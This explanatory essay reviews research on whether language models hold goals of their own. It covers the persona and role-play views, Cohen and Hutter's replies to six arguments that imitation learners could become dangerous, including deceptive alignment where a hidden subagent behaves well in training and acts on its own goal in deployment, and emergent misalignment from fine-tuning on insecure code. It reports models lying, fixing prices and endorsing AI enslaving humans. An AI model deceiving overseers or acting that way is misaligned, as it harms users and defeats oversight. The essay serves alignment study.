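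On the role-play account, a character's words don't prove what aims the network has, whether the character is a villain or harmless. Marks and colleagues describe several rival views of what lies behind an assistant. On one, an alien agent plays the assistant for its own reasons. On another, a human-like character plays it. On a third, the network is like an operating system on which the assistant runs, and any aims are the assistant's. An ordinary conversation could look the same in all of these cases. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), a later statement of the role-play view, also allows that persistent memory and a longer lifetime could narrow the gap between playing a character with desires and having them.

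### Evidence beyond the wording

Actions are often more informative than tone because an observer can check their effects. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues mention, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Anyone with records of the agreements and the true costs could discover this, however courteous the messages were. But since the instructions set the goal of making money, these actions showed what the model would do to achieve that goal, not that it had a new one.

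A single action can also fit several explanations. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters from 40 stories and compared each character's choice with what the same model did without the character. In about three in four of the 3,846 choices, the model's default was already something the character would accept, so the action could have come from either. The remaining quarter were informative because the model tended to hold back where the character would have pressed on.

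An investigator should therefore look for situations in which the candidate goals call for different behaviour, and check whether one of them still predicts the behaviour correctly as the setting changes. In an unusual example, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem and a request for a harmful program. The text stopped just before the result. The model chose the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the one that led to the harmful request 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So a preference from post-training affected the text even though the model was writing the user's words, not the assistant's. Marks and colleagues do not think this settles which of the rival views is right.

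When an action fits more than one goal, measuring the agent's internal calculations can sometimes show which goal it has. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money, or she may be in love with him and want him to win hers. If she calls because her cards suggest she will win, she wants the money, but if she calls because Bob's confidence suggests she will lose, she wants him to have it. This method works only if the observer has correctly identified what each step of the calculation represents, which is much harder in a neural network than in a few lines of labelled code.

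Current methods of looking inside a model give mixed results. Weckauff and colleagues found that the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless answers is almost at right angles to the one that separates bad self-ratings from good ones. That would help to explain how a model's conduct and self-description can differ, but not why they differed in only three of the six versions, since the two directions were nearly at right angles in all six. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment, a more intensive kind of character training made Llama defend its character's false beliefs 62% of the time. This was slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its own falsehoods, although the probe showed a shift less than half as large as the misaligned model's. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, none of the tools that read or altered the target's activations did as well as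 the best tools that only changed its prompts. One of the activation tools, which steered the target towards honesty, lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

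## Whether a pure predictor of human text could develop a goal of its own

Post-training rewards some outputs over others, so an assistant's unexpected goal might have come from the reward. A base model is trained only to predict the next token. If that training alone could give it a goal separate from those of the characters it writes, every assistant might start out with such a goal.

### The argument from good imitation

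Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that *imitation learners*, systems that learn only to act or write as their human demonstrators would, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A base model trained only on human text is one example. They point out that no person has ever taken control of humanity, and that very few people who did so would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from any human, yet its training pushes it to be indistinguishable from humans. They conclude that anyone who predicts that imitation learning would cause extinction needs to show carefully where the training would go wrong.

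The paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. Its abstract lists the same six opposing arguments as the preprint and states that the paper will explain why they go wrong. The preprint's abstract also claimed that advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction. The journal's abstract omits that sentence, though the title is unchanged. In the preprint, Cohen and Hutter rewrite all six arguments as numbered steps and fill in gaps in the originals, so the steps are partly their own.

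The opening case relies on the fact that no person has taken control of humanity, but nobody has ever been able to, so history is weak evidence of what people would do with that ability. Some people have taken as much power as they could get, and a faithful imitator of such a person might go further if it had the means. If a good imitator also shared human limits, it would never have the means, but its safety would then depend on its weakness, and that protection shrinks as systems become more capable. The premise about extinction is more secure, since hardly anyone wants their own family dead, but it still extrapolates to a position that nobody has been in.

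Extinction is also a very demanding standard of harm. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues think training on human text plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Cohen co-wrote both papers, and their claims are compatible, because a system can acquire a drive to protect itself and still be no more dangerous than a person with that drive. Such drives would be inherited goals, which belong to the characters in the text. The whole argument assumes that the demonstrations come from ordinary people, which is false if an attacker has planted some of them.

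### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Cohen and Hutter treat imitation as the prediction of what a human would do. But predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Even nonsense words are easier to make up than to predict. Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of large prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The author only had to multiply, but a network that reads the product first would have to factor it to predict the primes, and factoring is far harder. Scientists learn their results from an experiment, but a network predicting the results section of their paper has to guess them from the description of the method.

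The order of the text also matters. If a record of a chess game names the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor has to work out which moves lead to that result. Someone could then ask it for a game that White wins and perhaps get stronger play than the people in the training games could produce.

So the loss can keep falling after a network reaches human ability, and training on text written by people does not limit the network to what people can do. But we can't infer from this what any actual network will learn, because a system that is far from perfect at a task may lack the abilities that perfect performance requires. For example, in a version of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance but in encrypted form, perfect play requires breaking the code, but a system could win a third of its games without making any progress on the code.

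We also can't tell from a low loss whether a network does its most useful thinking in order to predict people or by copying how they think. One could test this by asking a model to forecast how a news story will turn out, and separately asking it to write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the same story. If the written reasoning leads to better forecasts, a good part of the model's ability comes from following steps that people have found useful. The balance may change as models improve. The distinction matters here because reasoning copied from a character normally serves that character's aims, so an aim of the model's own is more likely to arise in the machinery that works out what all the characters will do.

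*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats this greater reach as an advantage. According to the paper, there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it learned from, while a predictor can produce text by people unlike any it has seen. For example, if a prompt described a future with much better researchers, the predictor would write what they would write. The paper considers this potentially as safe as imitation, since some conceivable human could still produce the output.

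That depends on the predicted author being human. Suppose that, in the future a prompt describes, AI systems write 20% of research papers, and that an AI system is ten times as likely as a human to write a paper as good as the one requested. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an AI author is

$$\frac{0.2\times 10}{0.2\times 10+0.8\times 1}\approx 0.71$$

A good predictor would then mostly write what it predicts an AI system would write. If its predictions assume that the system has hidden aims, the paper it writes may serve those aims. Cohen and Hutter's opening case does not cover this, because the predicted behaviour is no longer human. The predictor needs no goal of its own for this to be dangerous, because the aims would belong to the AI system imagined as the paper's author.

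### Planning inside a predictor

A network that predicts people well may contain a part that plans. It might need that part to model how people plan, or to decide how to predict them.

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, argued briefly that a system that can simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter add the conclusion he seems to intend, that the part of the system that does this reasoning will probably discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and will do so.

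They accept that the network would be able to plan, but give two reasons why it would not follow that it has a goal of its own. First, people plan fairly well but a little lazily, and a network that predicts them needs to model only that kind of planning, not a planner that would use every resource in the universe. Second, a planning routine needs to be given a goal, a set of available actions and an account of what those actions do. Suppose the network is predicting someone who manufactures computers. The routine might work out which keystrokes would send the right emails and pay the suppliers, but the network uses the result, a set of numbers in memory, to predict what the person will type, and doesn't send any emails. To carry out a plan of its own, the routine would have to work out what to write into the memory of the machine it runs on to achieve some goal in the outside world, and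 predicting a manufacturer never requires that calculation.

This is a good answer to the argument as stated. A novelist can work out how a murderer would hide a body without wanting to hide one, and a network may likewise plan toward goals it does not have. In the earlier experiment on a coding assistant, a goal state controlled what the model wrote next, but that goal came from the prompt.

The answer depends on nobody carrying out the plan. If developers use software to connect the model to an email account and send whatever it writes, they supply the step that Cohen and Hutter found missing, and a plan worked out for a character takes effect in the world. The goal is still the character's, so the result depends on which character the model is predicting.

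In an older argument, from 2008, Yudkowsky says that very good prediction sometimes requires a part of the predictor to decide what to think about, and that these decisions must serve the goal of accurate prediction. He argues that most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, so this part of the predictor will recognise that and seek control.

Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting the next action accurately is a very short-term goal, which makes a long effort to gain control less useful. Their main reply is that this part would have little reason to look for ways to influence the outside world. They consider two views it could hold about the effects of its choices. Under Model N, its choices affect only the computation that leads to the prediction, while under Model M they also affect the rest of the Earth through the computer's hardware. Both models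 fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no noticeable effect on its surroundings until it produces an output. Model N is much simpler, so the part has little reason to take Model M seriously.

A good predictor already contains a lot of information about the Earth, including the computer, but Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M needs more than this. A planner needs to know what would happen if it made choices it will not actually make, and even a complete description of the Earth includes only the choice it does make. To compare alternatives, Model M needs an additional rule specifying which machine changes, and how, for each possible choice, and the laws of physics do not supply one.

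This seems right for a network that makes one prediction at a time from a fixed set of documents, but it is less convincing if the network's outputs return as training data. A developer may publish a model's writing on the web, collect it with other pages and continue training the same model on it. The text the model has to predict would then show the effects of its past choices, which would be some evidence for Model M. Bengio and colleagues propose to rule this out with a "disinterested" predictor. It would never learn from its own deployed outputs, and the outcomes of using it would not influence which predictors its developers chose later.

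### Whether optimal planning is simpler than human planning

David Krueger's argument is harder to answer because it depends on which explanations learning systems arrive at. His 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* considers a flexible model, biased toward simple explanations, that learns to imitate human decisions. The model should presumably end up with a good approximation of the process behind those decisions, which involves planning. Imitating planners therefore seems especially likely to produce a learned optimiser inside the network.

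The network might learn a dangerous kind of planning. Cohen and Hutter argue that "accomplish X optimally" is often simpler than "accomplish X as a human would", which has to include people's habits, errors and limited patience. At some point, optimal action may be the simplest description of some of the human actions in the training data. The network will then pursue X optimally in similar situations, which typically involves taking control of humanity to ensure X.

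One part of the reply is that training would correct this. Suppose chess players of a certain strength find the best move 60% of the time. A network that assumes optimal play might give the best move a probability of 0.99 and all other moves together 0.01. Its average loss per move is at least

$$-0.6\log 0.99-0.4\log 0.01\approx 1.85$$

If a network only has to predict whether the player finds the best move, and gives that move a probability of 0.6, its loss is 0.67. (Predicting exactly which other move the player chooses would add to both figures.) The difference is large and comes up at every move, so training has many chances to teach the network that people make mistakes.

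Krueger might answer that in some situations all the recorded actions are optimal. The data from those situations fit both the explanation that people are acting like people and the explanation that they are acting optimally, so the network would favour the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter reply that the network has to explain the whole dataset, and it is simpler to suppose that people always act like people than that they do so almost everywhere but act like perfect optimisers in a few special situations. Developers also could not easily build a dataset made up entirely of optimal actions, because humans generally cannot recognise which actions are optimal.

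They also find that the argument uses two ideas of competence. At first, optimal action means something like sensible, careful work, which is why it seems to fit the human data. Later it means taking over the world just to be sure of success, which no human has ever done. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of one paper is easy to distinguish from a planner that first secures all available resources.

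This reply seems strong against the extreme conclusion. The actions in the data rule out a planner that always grabs every resource, since it would be bad at predicting almost everything people do. They are much weaker evidence against smaller departures. A network might represent a person as a good planner plus a set of corrections for typical human mistakes. In familiar situations the corrections would be accurate, so the loss would be the same as for any other good model of the person. In an unfamiliar situation, such as running a system more powerful than any person has controlled, the network might have no suitable corrections and fall back on the planner. Its behavior would then depend on its inductive biases, as in the example of the two IT assistants.

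Cohen and Hutter also consider the worry that the network might settle on the wrong explanation if the human and optimal explanations lie close together inside it. They answer that an advanced learning system would probably make the small change to the better explanation. This answer holds only where the better explanation improves the predictions, because the loss does not favor either explanation when both predict the same words.

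So the exchange suggests that a predictor is unlikely to seek total control, but it doesn't show that a predictor's planning will stay humanlike in situations no human has been in.

### Mistaken ideas about where the text comes from

In two other arguments, the network forms a strange idea of who or what produced its data. One of these arguments is much more realistic than the other.

Gwern Branwen, a writer and researcher, published a story in 2022 in which an AI system comes to resemble a fictional one. Cohen and Hutter take from it the argument that an imitator of human text comes to treat its recent words as part of a superintelligence's origin story and predicts how that story continues. The machine in that story takes control and causes human extinction, so the imitator would do the same. They add that Branwen considers this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

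The first reply is that the usual explanation, that people on Earth wrote the text, is also the true one. A network would stop using it mainly if someone deliberately set up the story, as with ChaosGPT, a program whose prompt cast a language model as a destructive AI. The second reply is that the human author of such a story does not know how to take over the world. The author can describe a strategy and then simply write that it worked. If an internet terminal carried out the character's commands as the author wrote them, the author would not take over the world, and neither would an imitator of the author.

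That argument is persuasive about world domination, but human authors know how to write threatening letters and working malicious code, so an imitator can produce them too. The argument also concerns a persona's goal. A model that continues the story has accurately predicted a hostile character, which gives no reason to think that the network shares the character's hostility.

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a far more abstract argument. He considered a predictor that weighs many possible explanations of its data and favours the simple ones. In the standard formal version, each explanation is a computer program, and each additional bit of length halves its initial weight. One program might simulate a world containing intelligent beings who realise that a predictor elsewhere may be simulating them. These beings would broadcast data that matches the predictor's data.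 Once the predictor relied on their program, they would insert well-timed errors that serve their own interests, perhaps by leading people to build a machine that acts for them.

The beings do not know what data to match, so they have to guess. In Christiano's account, they choose at random among worlds that are important and easy to exploit, and ours is supposedly one of these. Cohen and Hutter reply that the predictor could then make the same choice directly. "The data comes from a random important and exploitable world" seems simpler than "intelligent beings are broadcasting data from a random important and exploitable world", since the second hypothesis also has to include a description of the beings. Both hypotheses have to include which world it is and where in it the data comes from, so adding the beings does not make that part shorter. If the hypothesis with the beings were simpler,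 people would have the same reason to believe that a demon has been feeding them false experiences all their lives.

Nobody has counted how many bits it takes to describe the beings or to describe an "important and exploitable" world directly, so we don't know which hypothesis is simpler. If describing the beings takes even 20 more bits, their hypothesis would start with about a millionth of the weight of its rival. Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the systems people will end up building. The argument also assumes a search through all possible programs, whereas training a current language model gradually adjusts a network's weights. Of the six arguments, it gives the least reason to worry about those models.

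### A part that predicts well in order to act later

The last argument concerns a possibility that Evan Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. It comes from their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which introduced the term "mesa-objective". Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitation by comparing two networks that predict human behaviour equally well.

The first network simulates what a person might do and outputs the corresponding probabilities. The second contains a subagent, a goal-directed part that controls the output. The subagent believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that training will change it if the network predicts badly, and that its outputs will affect the outside world once people start to use the network. Its goal is something other than accurate prediction, so it lets the network predict well during training to avoid being changed,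 and waits until deployment to pursue that goal. Both networks have the same loss. Hubinger and colleagues say that the second kind of network might arise, but they don't argue that training is more likely to produce it than the first.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the 2019 paper concern agents that learn from rewards, so an argument based on them does not automatically carry over to other kinds of training. Hubinger has said that the position also applies to imitation learners, so Cohen and Hutter answer it for that case too.

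They first answer that the three beliefs would not arise naturally. A subagent exists only because it helps the network predict, and it can do this without considering anything after the current calculation. People take it for granted that the world continues because their survival depends on it, but a subagent could do its job well while treating its environment as ending with each prediction. It also doesn't need a belief about which object in the world it is, since current planning programs compare the consequences of actions without one.

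One part of this answer is weaker now that training text contains many descriptions of how language models work, including the difference between training and deployment. A network can learn these facts by predicting text. But it would also have to apply them to itself and have goals about what happens after the current prediction, and predicting text gives it no evident reason to do either.

Their second answer is that the subagent could not protect itself. Another part of the second network has to calculate what a human would do, and during training the subagent's only useful function is to approve that part's result. A fixed "yes" would work as well, so training should replace the subagent with something simpler, or use its weights for something more helpful, such as recognising unusual cases. The subagent cannot prevent this by choosing its outputs carefully, because any output except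 approval would make the prediction worse.

A simple formula shows where this second answer is strong and where it is less certain. Let h be the probability that the human-predicting part gives to the correct next token, and u the probability that the subagent would give it if it pursued its own goal. Let g, between 0 and 1, be how fully the subagent approves h. The network's probability for the correct token is

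$$q=g\,h+(1-g)\,u$$

If w is one of the subagent's weights and the subagent approves fully, so that g = 1, then the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log q)}{\partial w}=-\frac{h-u}{h}\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial w}$$

Training changes a weight in proportion to this slope. If h and u differ and a small change in w would affect how strongly the subagent approves, the slope is not zero and training alters the subagent. Cohen and Hutter think this is by far the more likely case, because a subagent has a great many weights and only one acceptable choice. But if the subagent approves so firmly that small changes in its weights barely affect this, ∂g/∂w is close to zero, so the slope is too, and training barely changes the subagent.

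Such a subagent could survive for a time, but only because training had no effect on it. The formula omits several effects that would tend to degrade it. Many training methods steadily shrink weights that do not help. Other parts of the network might also use the subagent's weights, in which case every update to improve those parts would alter the subagent. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists of recordings. If training continues on pictures alone, its ability to recognise artists decays. They do not claim to have a proof, and they acknowledge that the answer depends on the network's design and is more complicated if the same weights do several jobs or the network feeds its results back into itself.

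Neither side of this exchange offers experimental evidence. The replies are more convincing about how such a subagent would arise than about whether it could survive. To emerge from prediction alone, it would have to develop a goal and a plan for the future before either was useful to it, while competing for weights with parts that lower the loss. If something else had already created it, its survival would be a more open question. Even if it didn't help prediction, training might not remove it.

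### A guarantee for a more cautious imitator

All of this is about what training would probably produce, but there is a proof for one kind of imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) starts from the problem that a single early mistake can lead to completely different events. A language model faces this problem when it generates text. If it wrongly writes in a chess commentary that a queen has been captured, it has to continue from a position the game never reached, and further mistakes become more likely.

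The imitator starts with no knowledge of the demonstrator, a person it can still consult. At each step, it underestimates the probability of every available action by design, so the probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it requests more data from the demonstrator.

Suppose two explanations of the demonstrator are still plausible, and there are three possible actions. One simple way to be cautious is to take the lower probability for each action:

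| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Second explanation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Cautious imitator | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.85, so the imitator asks for help with probability 0.15. If the second explanation is correct, the demonstrator never takes action 3, and neither does the imitator, even though it hasn't yet identified the correct explanation. An ordinary predictor that gave each explanation equal weight would take action 3 with probability 0.025.

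More generally, let π(a) be the demonstrator's true probability for action a, and s the probability that the imitator asks for help. As long as the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator's own probability for a is no greater than π(a). If the demonstrator chooses the action whenever the imitator asks, the total probability that a happens is at most

$$\pi(a)+s\,\pi(a)=(1+s)\,\pi(a)$$

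The added risk at each step is therefore small when requests for help are rare. This is only a sketch of why the method can work. In their main result, Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability with the imitator also has an upper limit. They also prove that requests for help quickly become rarer.

The sketch works only if the imitator considers the correct explanation of the demonstrator and does not discard it, and if someone is available to answer. The demonstrator must also be unlikely to cause the dangerous event, because the sketch would allow an imitator of a reckless person to be just as reckless. If the "demonstrator" is the public web, fraud and threats do not meet this condition.

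Language models do not meet these conditions. During pre-training they learn from existing text by minimising an average loss, and they don't deliberately underestimate each token's probability or stop to ask a person what to write next. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) adds that keeping a reward-trained agent close to an ordinary Bayesian predictor does not reliably restrain it. The paper's 2024 preprint says that no state-of-the-art language model used the cautious method, and that how to approximate it with a practical amount of computation is an open question. So the theorem shows that safe imitation is possible in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that existing models are safe.

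### A hidden agent or a neutral engine

Marks and colleagues leave open where the agency in an AI assistant comes from. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about what one prefers. For their persona selection model, the question is whether someone who fully understood the Assistant's character would ever be surprised by the assistant's behavior.

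On the hidden-agent view, a pure predictor could develop a goal of its own. People often illustrate this view with a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. The network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only because this serves them. On the neutral-engine view, which Marks and colleagues compare to an operating system, the network only works out what the Assistant character would probably do. It is like a simulation with the Assistant inside it, and has no goals of its own.

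If the predictor has no goals of its own, developers can make an assistant safe by giving its character safe intentions. Any dangerous motives would probably be ones common in human writing, such as ambition or resentment, so developers would know to look for them. If the predictor does have its own goals, improving the character may change how the assistant behaves without changing those goals.

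Strange mistakes in a model's text do not settle whether the model has a goal of its own. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may be using the numbers in the book to send coded messages. Only in the last case would the text serve a purpose other than portraying the character.

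Marks and colleagues put most of the odd behaviour of current assistants in the first two groups. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 privately worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, told the user the equation was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They guess that the network was trying to portray a character about whom it had contradictory beliefs, one who is knowledgeable but tends to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Some meaningless strings of characters make a model comply with harmful requests. They attribute this effect to bugs that distort the model's portrayal of the Assistant. These explanations are reasonable, but if any odd output can count as a failed attempt to portray the character, odd outputs can hardly count against the theory.

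Some mistakes fit the neutral engine better than a hidden agent. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A human in the same position might say these things, so an engine that draws on human characters could easily produce them. They have no obvious benefit for a hidden agent, although an agent that imitated people imperfectly might make the same mistakes.

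Evidence for a hidden agent would be stronger if the words of many different characters always favoured the same outcome, even when this made the text less probable. The coin-toss experiment came close to testing this, because the post-trained model's preference appeared in words it wrote as the user. The base model showed no such preference, as one would expect of a neutral engine. But the experiment tested only one preference, so an agent that cared about something else could have produced the same result.

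## How later training can bring out goals that no training example states

Training a network only to predict text does little to give it goals of its own, but developers usually train it in other ways too. They *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and they reward some of its outputs over others. Either step can give an assistant goals that nobody wrote into the examples or the reward.

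### Insecure code and the security course

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Some answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued that AI should enslave humans, although no training example expressed any such opinion.

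A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but was reasonably coherent. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Because the rate depends so much on the questions, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports every rate with the question set that produced it.

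As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security course. Fine-tuning on these examples produced hardly any broad misalignment. Since the code was nearly the same in both cases, learning to write it cannot be the whole cause. The two cases differ in what the code implies about an assistant that supplies it.

The work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, and other groups have produced the effect with different data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% after fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields.

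But the effect does not appear in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the two code datasets, the insecure version gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the security-course version 4.5% to 8.0%, the opposite of what the effect predicts. Nadaf also cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein in which emergent misalignment largely failed to reproduce across open-weight models.

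### Evidence about a character, or a side effect

On the *persona account*, the fine-tuning examples act as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. The earlier calculation about the IT clerk and the fraudster shows how this could work. Suppose the network begins by treating a trustworthy assistant as 1,000 times as probable as a reckless one, and a reckless assistant is ten times as likely to hand over flawed code without a warning. After three examples, the odds of a reckless assistant are

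$$\frac{1}{1000}\times 10^3=1$$

so the two characters are equally probable. If the user wants the code for a security course, a trustworthy assistant is just as likely to supply it, each example multiplies the odds by 1, and nothing changes. Fine-tuning adjusts weights and does not literally compute odds, but the calculation shows why the stated reason for the code could matter more than the code.

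The rival explanation is a *by-product account*. Training changes whichever weights reduce the loss on the examples, and some of those weights also affect behaviour on other subjects. On this account, the network behaves worse on those subjects as a side effect, without making any inference about anyone's character.

Nadaf points out that the accounts lead to different predictions. If the persona account is right, the link between bad work in one field and bad conduct in others should exist before fine-tuning, and blocking the network's representation of the character should stop the misalignment from spreading. A fixed amount of bad advice should also do more damage if it covers several subjects, because someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money and sport is more clearly a bad adviser in general.

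### Removing and adding the character

To find such a representation, Nadaf gave the Qwen model the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Only the instruction changed, so any difference in the activations came from how the model represented the speaker. Repeating this for many responses gave a small set of directions, a *subspace*, for each of four fields: code, medicine, finance and sport. The four subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. Nadaf did all of this before any harmful fine-tuning.

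Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while deleting the subspace from its activations at every step. If h is a vector of activations and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the deletion replaces h with

$$h'=h-UU^{\top}h$$

so the network can't use those directions for anything. In separate runs, Nadaf deleted the same directions from the weight updates instead, or added them to the activations of a model that had never had the harmful fine-tuning.

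| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without the deletion, 27.5% when deleting a random subspace |
| Deleting it from the weight updates | 26.6% | 26.7% without the deletion |
| Adding it to the untouched model, at the highest dose that left answers coherent | 45.4% | 0.0% without the addition, and no effect from a random vector |

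The first and last rows are strong evidence that this subspace has a causal role. The middle row suggests that the weight changes that cause the misalignment do not lie along the directions through which the model expresses it. That may be why Nadaf's attempts to remove the character afterwards by editing the weights failed. After one such edit, about 97% of the representation was back inside the subspace the edit had cleared.

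But the deletion that prevented broad misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and its rate of bad advice in the trained field fell from 90% to zero. Nadaf may therefore have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, which would prevent broad misalignment under either explanation. Deleting the subspace from an already misaligned model removed only about a third of the misalignment. The model may express the rest in other ways, or the deletion may work less well after training.

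Measurements of the first training step partly support both accounts. That step pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder when the code was insecure than when the same insecure code was for a course, which fits the persona account. However, the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared, and a first step on harmless chat pushed harder than one on insecure code. Most of the early movement therefore has nothing to do with bad intent, as the by-product account would suggest.

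The prediction about spreading bad advice over several subjects has weak support. A model trained on four subjects gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, against an average of 15.4% for models trained on one subject with the same amount of text, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A model trained on only two subjects gave misaligned answers 41.0% of the time. Nadaf relies on the probability the model assigned to a set of prepared misaligned answers. That probability rose more than the effects of the separate subjects would explain, but one of the two comparisons behind this claim reversed when the measure also accounted for prepared good answers.

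### Tracing the character to text on the web

If the character exists before the fine-tuning, pre-training is the obvious source. Nadaf's experiment can't show this, because the Qwen model had already been through post-training. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that directions for evil and other traits appear very early in pre-training, which makes a pre-training origin plausible.

To look for the kind of text involved, Vetter and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's activations into a large number of separate features, many of which a person can interpret. For each of their four models, they compared a version fine-tuned on bad advice with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. The bad advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and *jailbreaks* (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). It weakened features for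 refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. Most of the features that changed had no evident connection with misalignment.

They tested which of these features mattered by strengthening them one at a time. About 20% of the features they had selected could cause misalignment in a well-behaved model. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature for a harmful jailbreak character produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. In many cases, strengthening a feature could also reduce misalignment in a misaligned model. Strengthening a feature for the assistant role in a misaligned Llama model reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

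To connect these features with pre-training, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 harmful features. Many of the top documents were about villains, domination and coercive control, including descriptions of fictional characters from fan sites. Others had no villain and shared only a mocking or cynical tone. The documents came from an open collection because the developers have not published the four models' training data. The ranking is also only a correlation, so the text that activates a feature may not be the text the model learned it from.

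Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the documents themselves, but the human-written text did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. They selected the most relevant documents, paired each with a suitable user question, and removed web clutter without changing the content or tone. The highest misalignment rate after fine-tuning on these was 4.6%, in a model that answered incoherently 32% of the time. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Fine-tuning on these raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of its answers incoherent. The rate was 4.0% with questions and answers based on random documents, so the villainous content made a difference once a model had rewritten it.

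Vetter and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, nobody had produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report a case that seems to contradict this. They fine-tuned Qwen models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. One dataset contained the most upvoted answers and the other the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

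The two results may be compatible. Vetter and colleagues had to put blog posts and fan pages into question-and-answer form, which forum answers already have. This suggests that the form matters more than whether a person or a model wrote the words. The studies also measured misalignment differently. Zhang and colleagues mostly used average scores, and their alignment score can fall when an answer is merely confused.

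The persona account does not easily explain the results from upvoted answers, because a popular answer to a chemistry question hardly suggests a malicious character. Zhang and colleagues discuss a more mundane possibility, *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before, here its safety training. They also found that evaluation questions whose internal representations overlapped more with those of the training questions shifted in more similar ways. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had learned a new way of answering and applied it to questions that resembled the training questions.

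### A damaged ability to keep characters apart

Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had four models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered every question ten times.

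GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The characters' judgements became cruder and less stable. Across the four models, a measure of how consistently a character repeated its own answers fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. The models showed no detectable loss of general ability on a knowledge test.

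The misaligned models differed from villains in at least one respect. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low, but most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, still rated both highly. Similarly, the insecure-code model that Weckauff and colleagues tested gave harmful answers but chose a description of a well-behaved system to describe itself.

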